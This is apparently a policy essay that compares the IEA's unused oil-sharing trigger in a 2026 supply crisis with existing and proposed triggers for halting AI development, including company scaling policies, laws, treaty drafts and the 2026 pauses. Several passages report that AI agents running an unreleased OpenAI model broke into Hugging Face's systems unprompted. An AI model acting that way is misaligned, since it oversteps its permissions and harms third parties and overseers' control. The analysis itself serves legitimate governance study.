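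The tests in Lantzke's 1980 letter would not have prevented activation. A war had caused the shortage, which seemed likely to last longer than the three months his argument implied. In its April report, the agency assumed that regular deliveries from the Gulf would resume by the middle of the year, four months after the war began, though below their previous level. It warned that this might be too optimistic.

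### The worst-hit members

Japan and Korea were the most likely to meet the selective trigger. Japan used 3.35 mb/d in February and Korea 2.46 mb/d. If these figures are close to the yearly average, Japan had to lose only about 0.23 mb/d to pass the 7 percent threshold, and Korea about 0.17 mb/d.

The IEA's reports do not show how much oil each member lost, but the fall in Gulf exports indicates the scale. Exports by all routes, including pipelines that avoid the strait, fell 64 percent in March, from 24.5 to 8.7 mb/d. If the loss fell evenly on the Gulf's customers, any member that had bought more than 11 percent of its oil there would have lost over 7 percent of its supply unless it found a substitute. A member that relied on the Gulf for half of its oil would have lost 32 percent. To stay below the threshold, it would have had to replace almost four-fifths of that loss while competing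 with every other importer for the same cargoes.

At least one member therefore probably met the condition for a time, before counting stocks. But Article 17 also requires consumption to fall by more than 7 percent, and the evidence for that is weaker. Korea's largest early cut was in the light fuels that its petrochemical plants use as raw material. The IEA lowered its forecast for these by 0.14 mb/d for March to May, a little under 6 percent of the country's oil consumption. It expected Japan's consumption to fall by only 0.06 mb/d for the whole year, partly because the government was spending 800 billion yen (about $5 billion) on fuel subsidies. Under the simpler test in the agency's manual, however, the small fall in consumption would not matter.

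Japan planned to sell 54 million barrels of government oil between late March and the end of April, or about 1.5 mb/d over five weeks. This was equal to 46 percent of its consumption. It then announced the release of another 35 million barrels. If the Secretariat counted these releases as supply, Japan could have lost half of its normal supply without reaching the threshold.

### What passed between members

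Sharing was meant to keep IEA members from competing with one another for scarce oil, but in 2026 they did compete. The IEA wrote in its April report that refiners "anxiously scrambled" to replace cargoes from the Gulf. Crude for immediate delivery rose to nearly $150 a barrel, far above futures prices. Asian refiners bought American crude that would otherwise have stayed on the Gulf Coast, and the IEA expected their demand to make it harder for European refineries to raise diesel output.

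Europe's most urgent problem was jet fuel. On 10 April the association of European airports warned of a "systemic" shortage unless the strait reopened within three weeks. The IEA calculated that some airports might run short once stocks fell below 23 days of consumption. Stocks would reach that level in June if Europe replaced only half of the jet fuel it normally bought from the Middle East, and by August if it replaced three-quarters. The risk varied widely between countries. Spain exported more jet fuel than it imported, while the United Kingdom imported 65 percent of what it used. An allocation among members might have evened out the risk, but a shortage of jet fuel alone would not have met the treaty's thresholds.

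Some governments restricted exports of refined products in the first two weeks of the war. The IEA's March report does not name them, but its April report mentions a ban by China, which is not an IEA member. In the autumn, when diesel prices reached record highs, President Donald Trump made the clearest threat by one member to withhold oil from others. He warned that the United States might ban diesel exports if the other G7 countries did not put more diesel on the market, as Abnett and Hansen report. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel through the IEA over the coming months, according to Enerdata's *G7 countries agree to release 100 mbl from emergency oil reserves* (2026). On 7 October the IEA decided to speed up its own release.

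Analysts and some governments doubted that the 100 million barrels were new. Members had promised 426 million barrels in March and had since delivered 325 million, leaving 101 million. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that on 15 October the Governing Board put the amount still to come at about 100 million, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel that members would release as soon as possible. The threat therefore seems to have brought forward oil that governments had already pledged.

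Because oil sharing was not in force, the United States could use its exports as leverage. The G7 agreed without the United States having to carry out its threat.

Help between members came mostly through the market, where buyers paid for the oil. EPRINC (2026), an American energy research foundation, reports that American exports of crude and refined products reached a record 13.1 mb/d in May, about 25 percent more than a year earlier. This increase of some 2.6 mb/d was about as large as all the members' stock releases at the time, though some of the exported oil may have come from the reserve and so be counted in both figures. Reuters' *IEA discussing further oil stock releases, Birol says* (2026) reports that Birol travelled to member countries and consulted governments in Asia and Europe about releasing more stocks "if necessary". The IEA's announcements describe no case in which a government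 sent oil to another member because that member was short.

### The debate that did not mention sharing

The treaty's sharing rules seem to have played no part in the public debate of 2026, and no proposal to activate or reform them became prominent. Governments and analysts argued instead about how much stored oil to release, how quickly, and whether to save fuel. Those arguments still bear on whether activating the rules would have been a good idea.

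The best argument for it comes from the IEA's own forecasts. Its April report included a "protracted case" in which the strait stayed largely closed. High prices, a weaker economy and the measures governments had already announced would reduce world consumption by 5 mb/d, but the world would still have to draw 6 mb/d from stocks, a total of almost 2 billion barrels by the end of the year. The agency called this rate "untenable" and concluded that "further deliberate demand reduction efforts" would soon be necessary.

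The treaty provides for a compulsory 7 percent cut in oil consumption. This would have saved the members 3.2 mb/d, more than they were releasing from storage, without drawing down their reserves. Even after subtracting the fall in consumption that the IEA expected anyway, the saving would have been more than 2 mb/d. Many members instead held down fuel prices. Japan subsidised fuel, France and Spain capped its price, and Italy and Spain cut taxes on it. These policies protected households, but they also encouraged people to keep using scarce oil. Korea's president asked people to save energy, and the IEA's *2026 Energy Crisis Policy Response Tracker* (2026) lists other national measures, but each government decided on its own.

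Poorer countries outside the agency took the more forceful measures. India rationed cooking gas, and governments in South and Southeast Asia restricted air travel, had public employees work from home, or closed businesses early. The IEA estimated that these steps might save up to 0.4 mb/d. Allocation among IEA members would not have helped these countries, and might have hurt them if it had helped members secure more of the available cargoes. The compulsory cut in members' consumption would have helped them by leaving more oil for everyone else and lowering its price.

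Vaitheeswaran (2026), who directs the energy security programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the best reason to think that activation was unnecessary. He argues that after six months of war the disruption had barely slowed global growth, and that falling demand had limited the damage more than anything else, including strategic reserves and American shale oil. According to the June edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), world consumption in the second quarter was 5 mb/d lower than a year earlier, which is the reduction the agency had assumed in its protracted case. The IEA also notes that Saudi Arabia raised its exports through the Red Sea from about 2 mb/d to more than 5 mb/d, and that a partial reopening of the strait in June temporarily stopped the fall in world stocks, although renewed fighting then threatened to restart it.

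The members' reserves also lasted, and in October their governments and public agencies still held about 1.1 billion barrels. A government asked to order rationing in April could have replied that it had plenty of oil left. It would have been right over the next six months, but it could not have known that in April, when the IEA was warning that its most optimistic forecast might fail.

Vaitheeswaran's argument convincingly explains why the world economy held up, but it is a weaker defence of leaving demand to the market. Consumption fell partly because people could not afford or obtain fuel, and countries with no vote in the IEA bore much of that burden. The case for the compulsory cut in demand was therefore stronger than in any earlier crisis, although the case for allocation was weak, as it had been in 1979, because oil was moving to whoever would pay.

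### Why the trigger stayed unused

The 2026 closure was the strongest case yet for using the sharing system as its founders intended. In 1979 the group's loss was well below 7 percent, and in 1990 it was close to 7 percent only until other producers filled the gap. In 2026 the ordinary method gives a loss of between 7 and 13 percent for three months in a row, after counting the extra production. The loss also resulted from a war and lasted long enough for members to complete every step in the treaty.

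The Secretariat may still have had a sound reason for making no finding. It may have learned from company questionnaires that the members lost much less than the world as a whole, because their buyers outbid others. Or it may have counted the stock release as supply, as the 1995 policy permits. Governments had already agreed on the release when the agency published its first estimate of the loss, so a response was under way before anyone could have completed a finding.

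The simplest explanation is that neither the Secretariat nor the members wanted to use the system. They had larger reserves than in 1974, forty years of practice planning stock releases, and no recent experience of allocation. The most powerful member would have had to give up the most oil, and its president was openly considering an export ban. This explanation fits the agency's behaviour since 1980, but it is still an inference. The IEA published enough data for outsiders to calculate a shortfall above 7 percent, but it did not publish its own calculation or a reason for not making one.

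## Triggers for halting AI development that exist or are proposed

An AI halt trigger needs the same parts as the oil trigger: a condition, someone to determine whether it is met, a default if nobody decides, a list of what must stop, and a way to end the halt. As of late 2026, the most detailed examples are in AI companies' own safety policies.

The condition in these policies usually combines a capability threshold with missing safeguards. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model could do, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. A company that reaches the threshold with adequate safeguards may continue, so it matters a great deal who decides what is adequate.

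### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause that applied regardless of what competitors did.

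The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the condition became less specific. In October 2024 the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds, and allowed six months instead of three between full assessments. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically required stronger safeguards, only further evaluation. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix beforehand. That reason is fair, but the change left outsiders with fewer ways to check whether a threshold had been crossed.

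On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard had to stop, and it activated the standard eight days later. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

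Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research). If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

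Anthropic does not commit to waiting if a competitor is close behind and careless. It gave this case as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the gap is deliberate. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because both commitments require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

### A threshold that was met

The threshold for automating AI research is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved by a factor of 9 in a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 81.

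In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If they justify going ahead largely by comparison with the risks from other developers, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers can criticise the assessment but have no veto.

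Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. In a stock market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research. Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

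The finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a clear lead. The other commitment would have required strong evidence that all the relevant competitors were safe. The finding does mean that a heavily redacted risk report on such a model must go to an outside reviewer.

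### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, limited both development and deployment by level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release models with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The exception for rivals weakened the commitment more than the allowance for "high risk" models did, because the old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

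OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches the Critical threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Development would have to stop only if the company judged the safeguards insufficient.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much more automatic rule, introduced in August 2026, for monitoring its models during training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As in the oil treaty, the default is to act when in doubt, but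 the rule covers one activity at a time and OpenAI's own staff carry it out.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model approached one of these levels before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take extra precautions. The February 2025 version says that adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. An internal body decides whether the safeguards are good enough for deployment. All three companies have made at least some commitments depend on what their competitors do.

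### Government commitments and law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. This is a stop condition, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the promise, because it allows the company to proceed when the risk from the whole industry is high.

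The White House accord of September 2026 appears to contain no halt trigger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) states that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

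California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it sets no condition under which they must stop development. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Crossing this threshold brings extra duties but does not require a halt. The European Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine it for refusing. This power is discretionary and applies to sales, so it does not automatically halt training.

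The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further on paper, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the code and the Californian law. The framework includes such a "systemic risk acceptance determination", but here too the company assesses itself.

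More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, but wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted pacing to give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it.

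In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human understanding.

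Officials would have to establish an unacceptable risk before they could block a model, while the waiting period would begin without any finding of danger. Lifland (2026) supports both proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, but expects disputes over blocking decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The group would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, though a limit on it could also stop harmless work.

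### Treaty proposals

The most detailed treaty drafts avoid the problem of activation because their bans apply from the start. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and monitor smaller ones. An international technical body would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking their use. The draft would also ban research that could make the limits ineffective, because better methods might produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

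The ban would apply to a model without anyone first having to predict what it could do. The difficult judgement would come at the end, when members decide whether development can safely resume. The main obstacle is getting governments to sign, since they would have to accept all the losses from a halt immediately instead of promising to accept them in a future emergency.

Lifland's group proposes something similar in a different order, with a condition for ending the halt instead of starting it. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

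Proposed "red lines" are closer to triggers but usually less complete. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Their appeal left governments to choose the exact lines and the inspectors.

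In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei's September essay, nobody had asked them to attack their targets, and the economic damage was minimal. The agents therefore probably did not cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, although it was meant to prevent this kind of behaviour, and no one was responsible for deciding whether they had crossed it.

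Anthropic has also discussed a conditional pause. As Fudan University describes it, leading laboratories in several countries would jointly suspend work under the same conditions, with effective verification. American and Chinese participation would be essential. Joint action would solve the competition problem that Anthropic cites in its policy, but either side could prevent the pause by staying out.

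The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Condition | Who makes the finding | Default | What must stop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it has a clear lead | Model can automate AI research, and no competitor is close | Company leadership | Work continues | Development and deployment, as needed | Strong safety argument, or loss of the lead |
| OpenAI, Critical threshold | Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Company leadership, on advice | Work continues until the company finds a problem | Development and deployment | Sufficient safeguards |
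| OpenAI, monitoring alert | Likely breach of a critical security boundary | Monitoring system, then staff | Pause after 30 minutes | The activity concerned | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level without adequate safeguards | Internal body | Deployment waits for approval | Mainly deployment | Approval of the safeguards |
| Seoul commitments | Risk above the company's own threshold | Each company | Work continues | Development or deployment | Risk falls below the threshold |
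| White House accord | None | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Commission considers it necessary | European Commission | Model stays on the market | Sales in the EU | Commission's decision |
| Amodei's proposed blocking power | Unacceptable risk to the public | Government | Work continues | Release, training or internal use | Not specified |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Significantly more capable model | Not specified | Wait begins | Using the model to improve future ones | After 60–90 days, unless extended |
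| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | International technical body | Ban applies | The training run | Members decide development is safe |

### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this access in stages. For two weeks, it also paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

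OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the incident and to signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concluded that the company could not rule this out. But the two-week pause seems to have ended by 18 August, in which case it began by 4 August, before the finding. The incident is therefore the more likely cause, although early test results may have contributed.

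A threshold set in advance did lead to a narrower pause. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra because the model might have Critical capabilities. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still paused because they did not yet meet this standard. This is the clearest case of a company's threshold stopping part of its work, and OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. But it was still writing the security requirements during those weeks, so only the threshold had been fixed beforehand. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework now that models were reaching its critical thresholds.

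On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

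No pre-set threshold seems to have caused the delay either. Anthropic had found its research threshold met that same month, so a connection is possible, but Amodei's explanation does not mention one. The company also chose the higher standard shortly before applying it. The July version of its policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The delay was thus a voluntary decision that the policy allows but does not require. It also has no measurable end point. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend it if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

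Anthropic announced two other restrictions at the same time. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. No finding of danger is needed to start or end this wait, though Anthropic still judges which models it covers.

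Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead without the underlying research slowing much. The group estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60–90-day wait would postpone it by about two months. These model results are uncertain, and the group favours a much longer pause.

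In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as inadequate. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. In that case, waiting 14 days after each generation would add 84 days in total.

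## Designing an AI halt trigger in light of the oil case

Oil sharing relieves a shortage, so some country usually stood to gain from the trigger, and Sweden asked for it in 1979. A halt to AI development would impose a burden and give no developer anything it lacks. Its benefit would be to prevent a disaster, and the public might never notice that it had. The treaty's closest parallel to a halt is the compulsory cut in consumption, which every member would have had to bear. No member is publicly known to have asked for that cut in 2026, even while the IEA was warning that consumption had to fall further. The oil record may therefore understate how reluctant companies and governments would be to start a halt. But they might also have a stronger reason to start one, because an AI disaster could do far more damage than any oil shortage so far.

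### What the record implies for each part

The oil trigger did not measure the price rise of 1979. This is strong evidence that a precise indicator can miss the harm its designers care about, but weak evidence about which indicator to use for AI. Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Capability tests come closer to measuring the harm, but they depend on what testers think to test for. A trigger that applied only to model releases would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model involved was unreleased.

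The need for judgement gave the Secretariat room to wait, as in Sweden's case. The 1979 case is strong evidence that judgement weakens a trigger, but the 2026 case is weaker evidence because the Secretariat may have had a sound reason that it did not publish. AI companies have even more room to wait, because their own leaders usually decide whether a threshold has been met, and deciding that it has could be expensive for them. An outside body could instead do the measuring by a set deadline, and a missed deadline could count as a finding that the threshold has been met. Under the oil treaty, by contrast, supporters of sharing had to win a majority if there was no finding.

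That weakness in the default is plain from the treaty's text, which is a strong reason for a default to also cover the stage before the finding. No one knows whether governments would have respected a finding, because the Secretariat never made one.

It is harder to say how much it mattered that the losers were known in advance. The United States, which would usually have had to give up oil, was reluctant to activate the system, but the members also had good economic objections to sharing. We cannot separate the two motives from the record, so the inference that known losers mattered is only moderately strong. In AI, the likely losers are the leading developers and their home countries. Most companies have avoided a heavy obligation by keeping their promises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would put development on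 hold until their safeguards were sufficient. Four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. A rule that took effect in a few years might be easier to accept, because the leading companies are closely matched and none can be sure it will be ahead by then.

Finally, IEA members always had a milder option. The record is strong evidence that a milder option tends to displace a heavier one, but only weak evidence that this is a mistake, because releasing stocks was often the better remedy. In AI, the milder option is often the prescribed response. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer whose model could help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction would strengthen security, limit how people can use the model and monitor it in real time, none of which requires a halt.

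### When a rule beats discretion

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let q be the chance that a halt is needed on a given occasion. The miss rate, m, is the chance of failing to halt when a halt is needed, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance of halting when it is not. A miss causes a loss L, and a needless halt costs C. The expected cost of any policy is then

q × m × L + (1 − q) × f × C

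A rule (R) has a lower expected cost than discretion (D) when

q(mD − mR)L > (1 − q)(fR − fD)C

The left side is the value of the extra disasters the rule prevents, and the right side is the cost of the extra needless halts.

Suppose that q is 0.1, so that 10 of every 100 occasions require a halt. If discretion misses half of these and the rule misses a tenth, discretion would miss five and the rule one. If discretion halts needlessly in 5 percent of the 90 safe cases and the rule in 20 percent, discretion would cause 4.5 needless halts and the rule 18. The rule would therefore prevent four more disasters than discretion but cause 13.5 more needless halts, so it is worthwhile only if L is more than about 3.4 times C.

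These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI. A rule could reach roughly the assumed rates by starting a halt when either of two independent indicators is triggered. If each indicator missed 30 percent of the dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 10 percent of the safe ones, the rule would miss 9 percent of the dangerous cases and raise a false alarm in 19 percent of the safe ones.

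The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Rule is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.4 × C |
| A halt is needed in 1 percent of cases | 37 × C |
| A halt is needed in 50 percent of cases | 0.4 × C |
| The rule misses 30 percent of dangerous cases | 6.8 × C |
| A halt prevents only a quarter of the loss, because rivals continue | 13.5 × C |

The oil case is a reason to distrust the rule's low miss rate in particular. Suppose officials make the finding only half the times the indicator requires it, and nobody halts without a finding. The rule would then miss 55 percent of the dangerous cases, more than discretion does, and still cause twice as many needless halts as discretion, so it would be worse however large L was.

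### Expectations and escape clauses

In the model, the danger is fixed, but developers will adapt to the policy they expect. The economists Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government which always does what is best at the moment can produce worse results than one that follows a rule. Their example is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they expect this protection.

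In the two-period version of their model, a government that chooses its policy in the second period treats people's first-period decisions as fixed. But those decisions depended partly on what people expected the government to do. Discretion leaves out the following effect:

(effect of expected later policy on earlier decisions) × (effect of those decisions on welfare)

Discretion gives the best result only if this product is zero. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem surprisingly arises even when all households are identical and there is no greedy ruler or conflict of interest.

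Like the house builders, an AI developer may have less reason to prepare safeguards if it expects the government to let it use any model it has already paid to train. A credible halt rule would give it more reason to prepare. Suppose that better preparation under the rule in the earlier example halves the chance that a halt is needed, from 10 to 5 percent. This lowers the required ratio of L to C only from 3.4 to 3.2, because most of the rule's cost comes from needless halts. If preparation also halves the rule's false-alarm rate, the ratio falls to 1.1. The incentive therefore matters much more if the trigger depends on tested safeguards as well as capability than if it depends on capability alone.

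However, Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules does not solve the problem of a bad indicator. It holds even when policymakers know exactly what their actions will do, and with AI they are far from knowing that. Rules can also create bad incentives. Activating the oil-sharing trigger for Sweden, for example, would have rewarded its price controls.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, perhaps with a two-year delay before new rules take effect. AI companies can change their policies much faster, as Anthropic did when it narrowed a security standard shortly before activating it.

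Research on trade agreements suggests a compromise. An escape clause lets a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that first negotiate the penalty for using such a clause and then repeatedly set their trade barriers under domestic pressures they cannot predict. If there is no penalty, governments use the clause all the time. If the penalty is too high, they abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe. An agreement with a moderate penalty, which Rosendorff and Milner call "rules with costly discretion", is easier to reach and lasts longer.

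The oil treaty had no escape clause that set conditions for opting out, and members could avoid sharing without giving anything in return as long as the Secretariat made no finding. An AI agreement could instead let a government or company continue after a trigger if it met conditions fixed in advance, such as publishing its evidence, admitting inspectors and accepting a smaller training run.

An escape clause would suit limited risks better than catastrophic ones. Trading partners can tolerate a temporary tariff because they will deal with each other again and may need the same favour, but a single use of the clause could be enough to release a dangerous model. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, including the SALT treaties on nuclear weapons, have no such clause.

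### A trigger that works by itself

American stock exchanges halt all share trading when prices fall too far in a day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their industry regulator with advice from trading and investment firms, describes how this worked early in the Covid-19 pandemic. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent stops trading until the next day. Software checks the index every second, so nobody has to decide whether there is an emergency.

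Trading stopped at the 7 percent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, once only a second after the market opened. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities in time. A futures exchange whose staff had to stop trading by hand was about a minute late, and investors traded some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

Price swings became smaller after trading resumed, although the index often fell further. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It was assessing its own members' rules, but independent evidence supports this conclusion. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile just after reopening but also increased purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and it suggests that on balance they helped to stabilise the market.

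The exchanges needed several attempts to set the threshold. In 1988 they set two thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index, the lower one equal to a 12 percent fall. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a 4.5 percent fall stopped trading, even though the exchanges had raised the threshold that January. The consensus afterwards was that the fall had not justified a halt, and the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, the lowest at 10 percent. In May 2010 the index fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes, without reaching that threshold, so they lowered it to 7 percent.

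A fixed limit on computing power could similarly become outdated as training methods improve. Market regulators could correct both errors with little lasting harm because a crash usually leaves the exchanges intact, but AI regulators might not get the chance to correct theirs.

Some experts also worried that traders would rush to sell as the index approached the threshold, as had apparently happened in China. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of this at the 7 percent threshold in March 2020, but it had little data. AI developers might similarly rush, for example to finish a training run before an expected halt.

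The exchanges also test their circuit breakers four times a year, whereas IEA members grew reluctant in the 1990s to rehearse oil allocation. Circuit breakers are good evidence that people accept an automatic halt when it is short and the indicator is clear, but weak evidence that governments would accept one that lasts months and is based on a disputed measurement.

### A trigger that a few states can start

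The "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran works without a mechanical indicator. The Security Council lifted its sanctions under a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), lets any state taking part in the agreement notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they return after 30 days unless it is adopted (UN News, 2025). Any permanent member can veto that resolution, so the veto, which normally prevents the Council from acting, here helps restore the sanctions.

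France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later the Council rejected an extension of the relief by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. On 28 September, EEAS's *Iran* (2025), a statement by the European Union's foreign policy chief, confirmed that the sanctions were back.

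Three governments had therefore restored sanctions that Russia and China opposed and could have vetoed under the usual procedure. No neutral official had to make a finding first, although international inspectors had documented Iran's breaches. The three governments also had less to lose than Iran. The case is strong evidence that a reversed default can survive opposition from powerful states.

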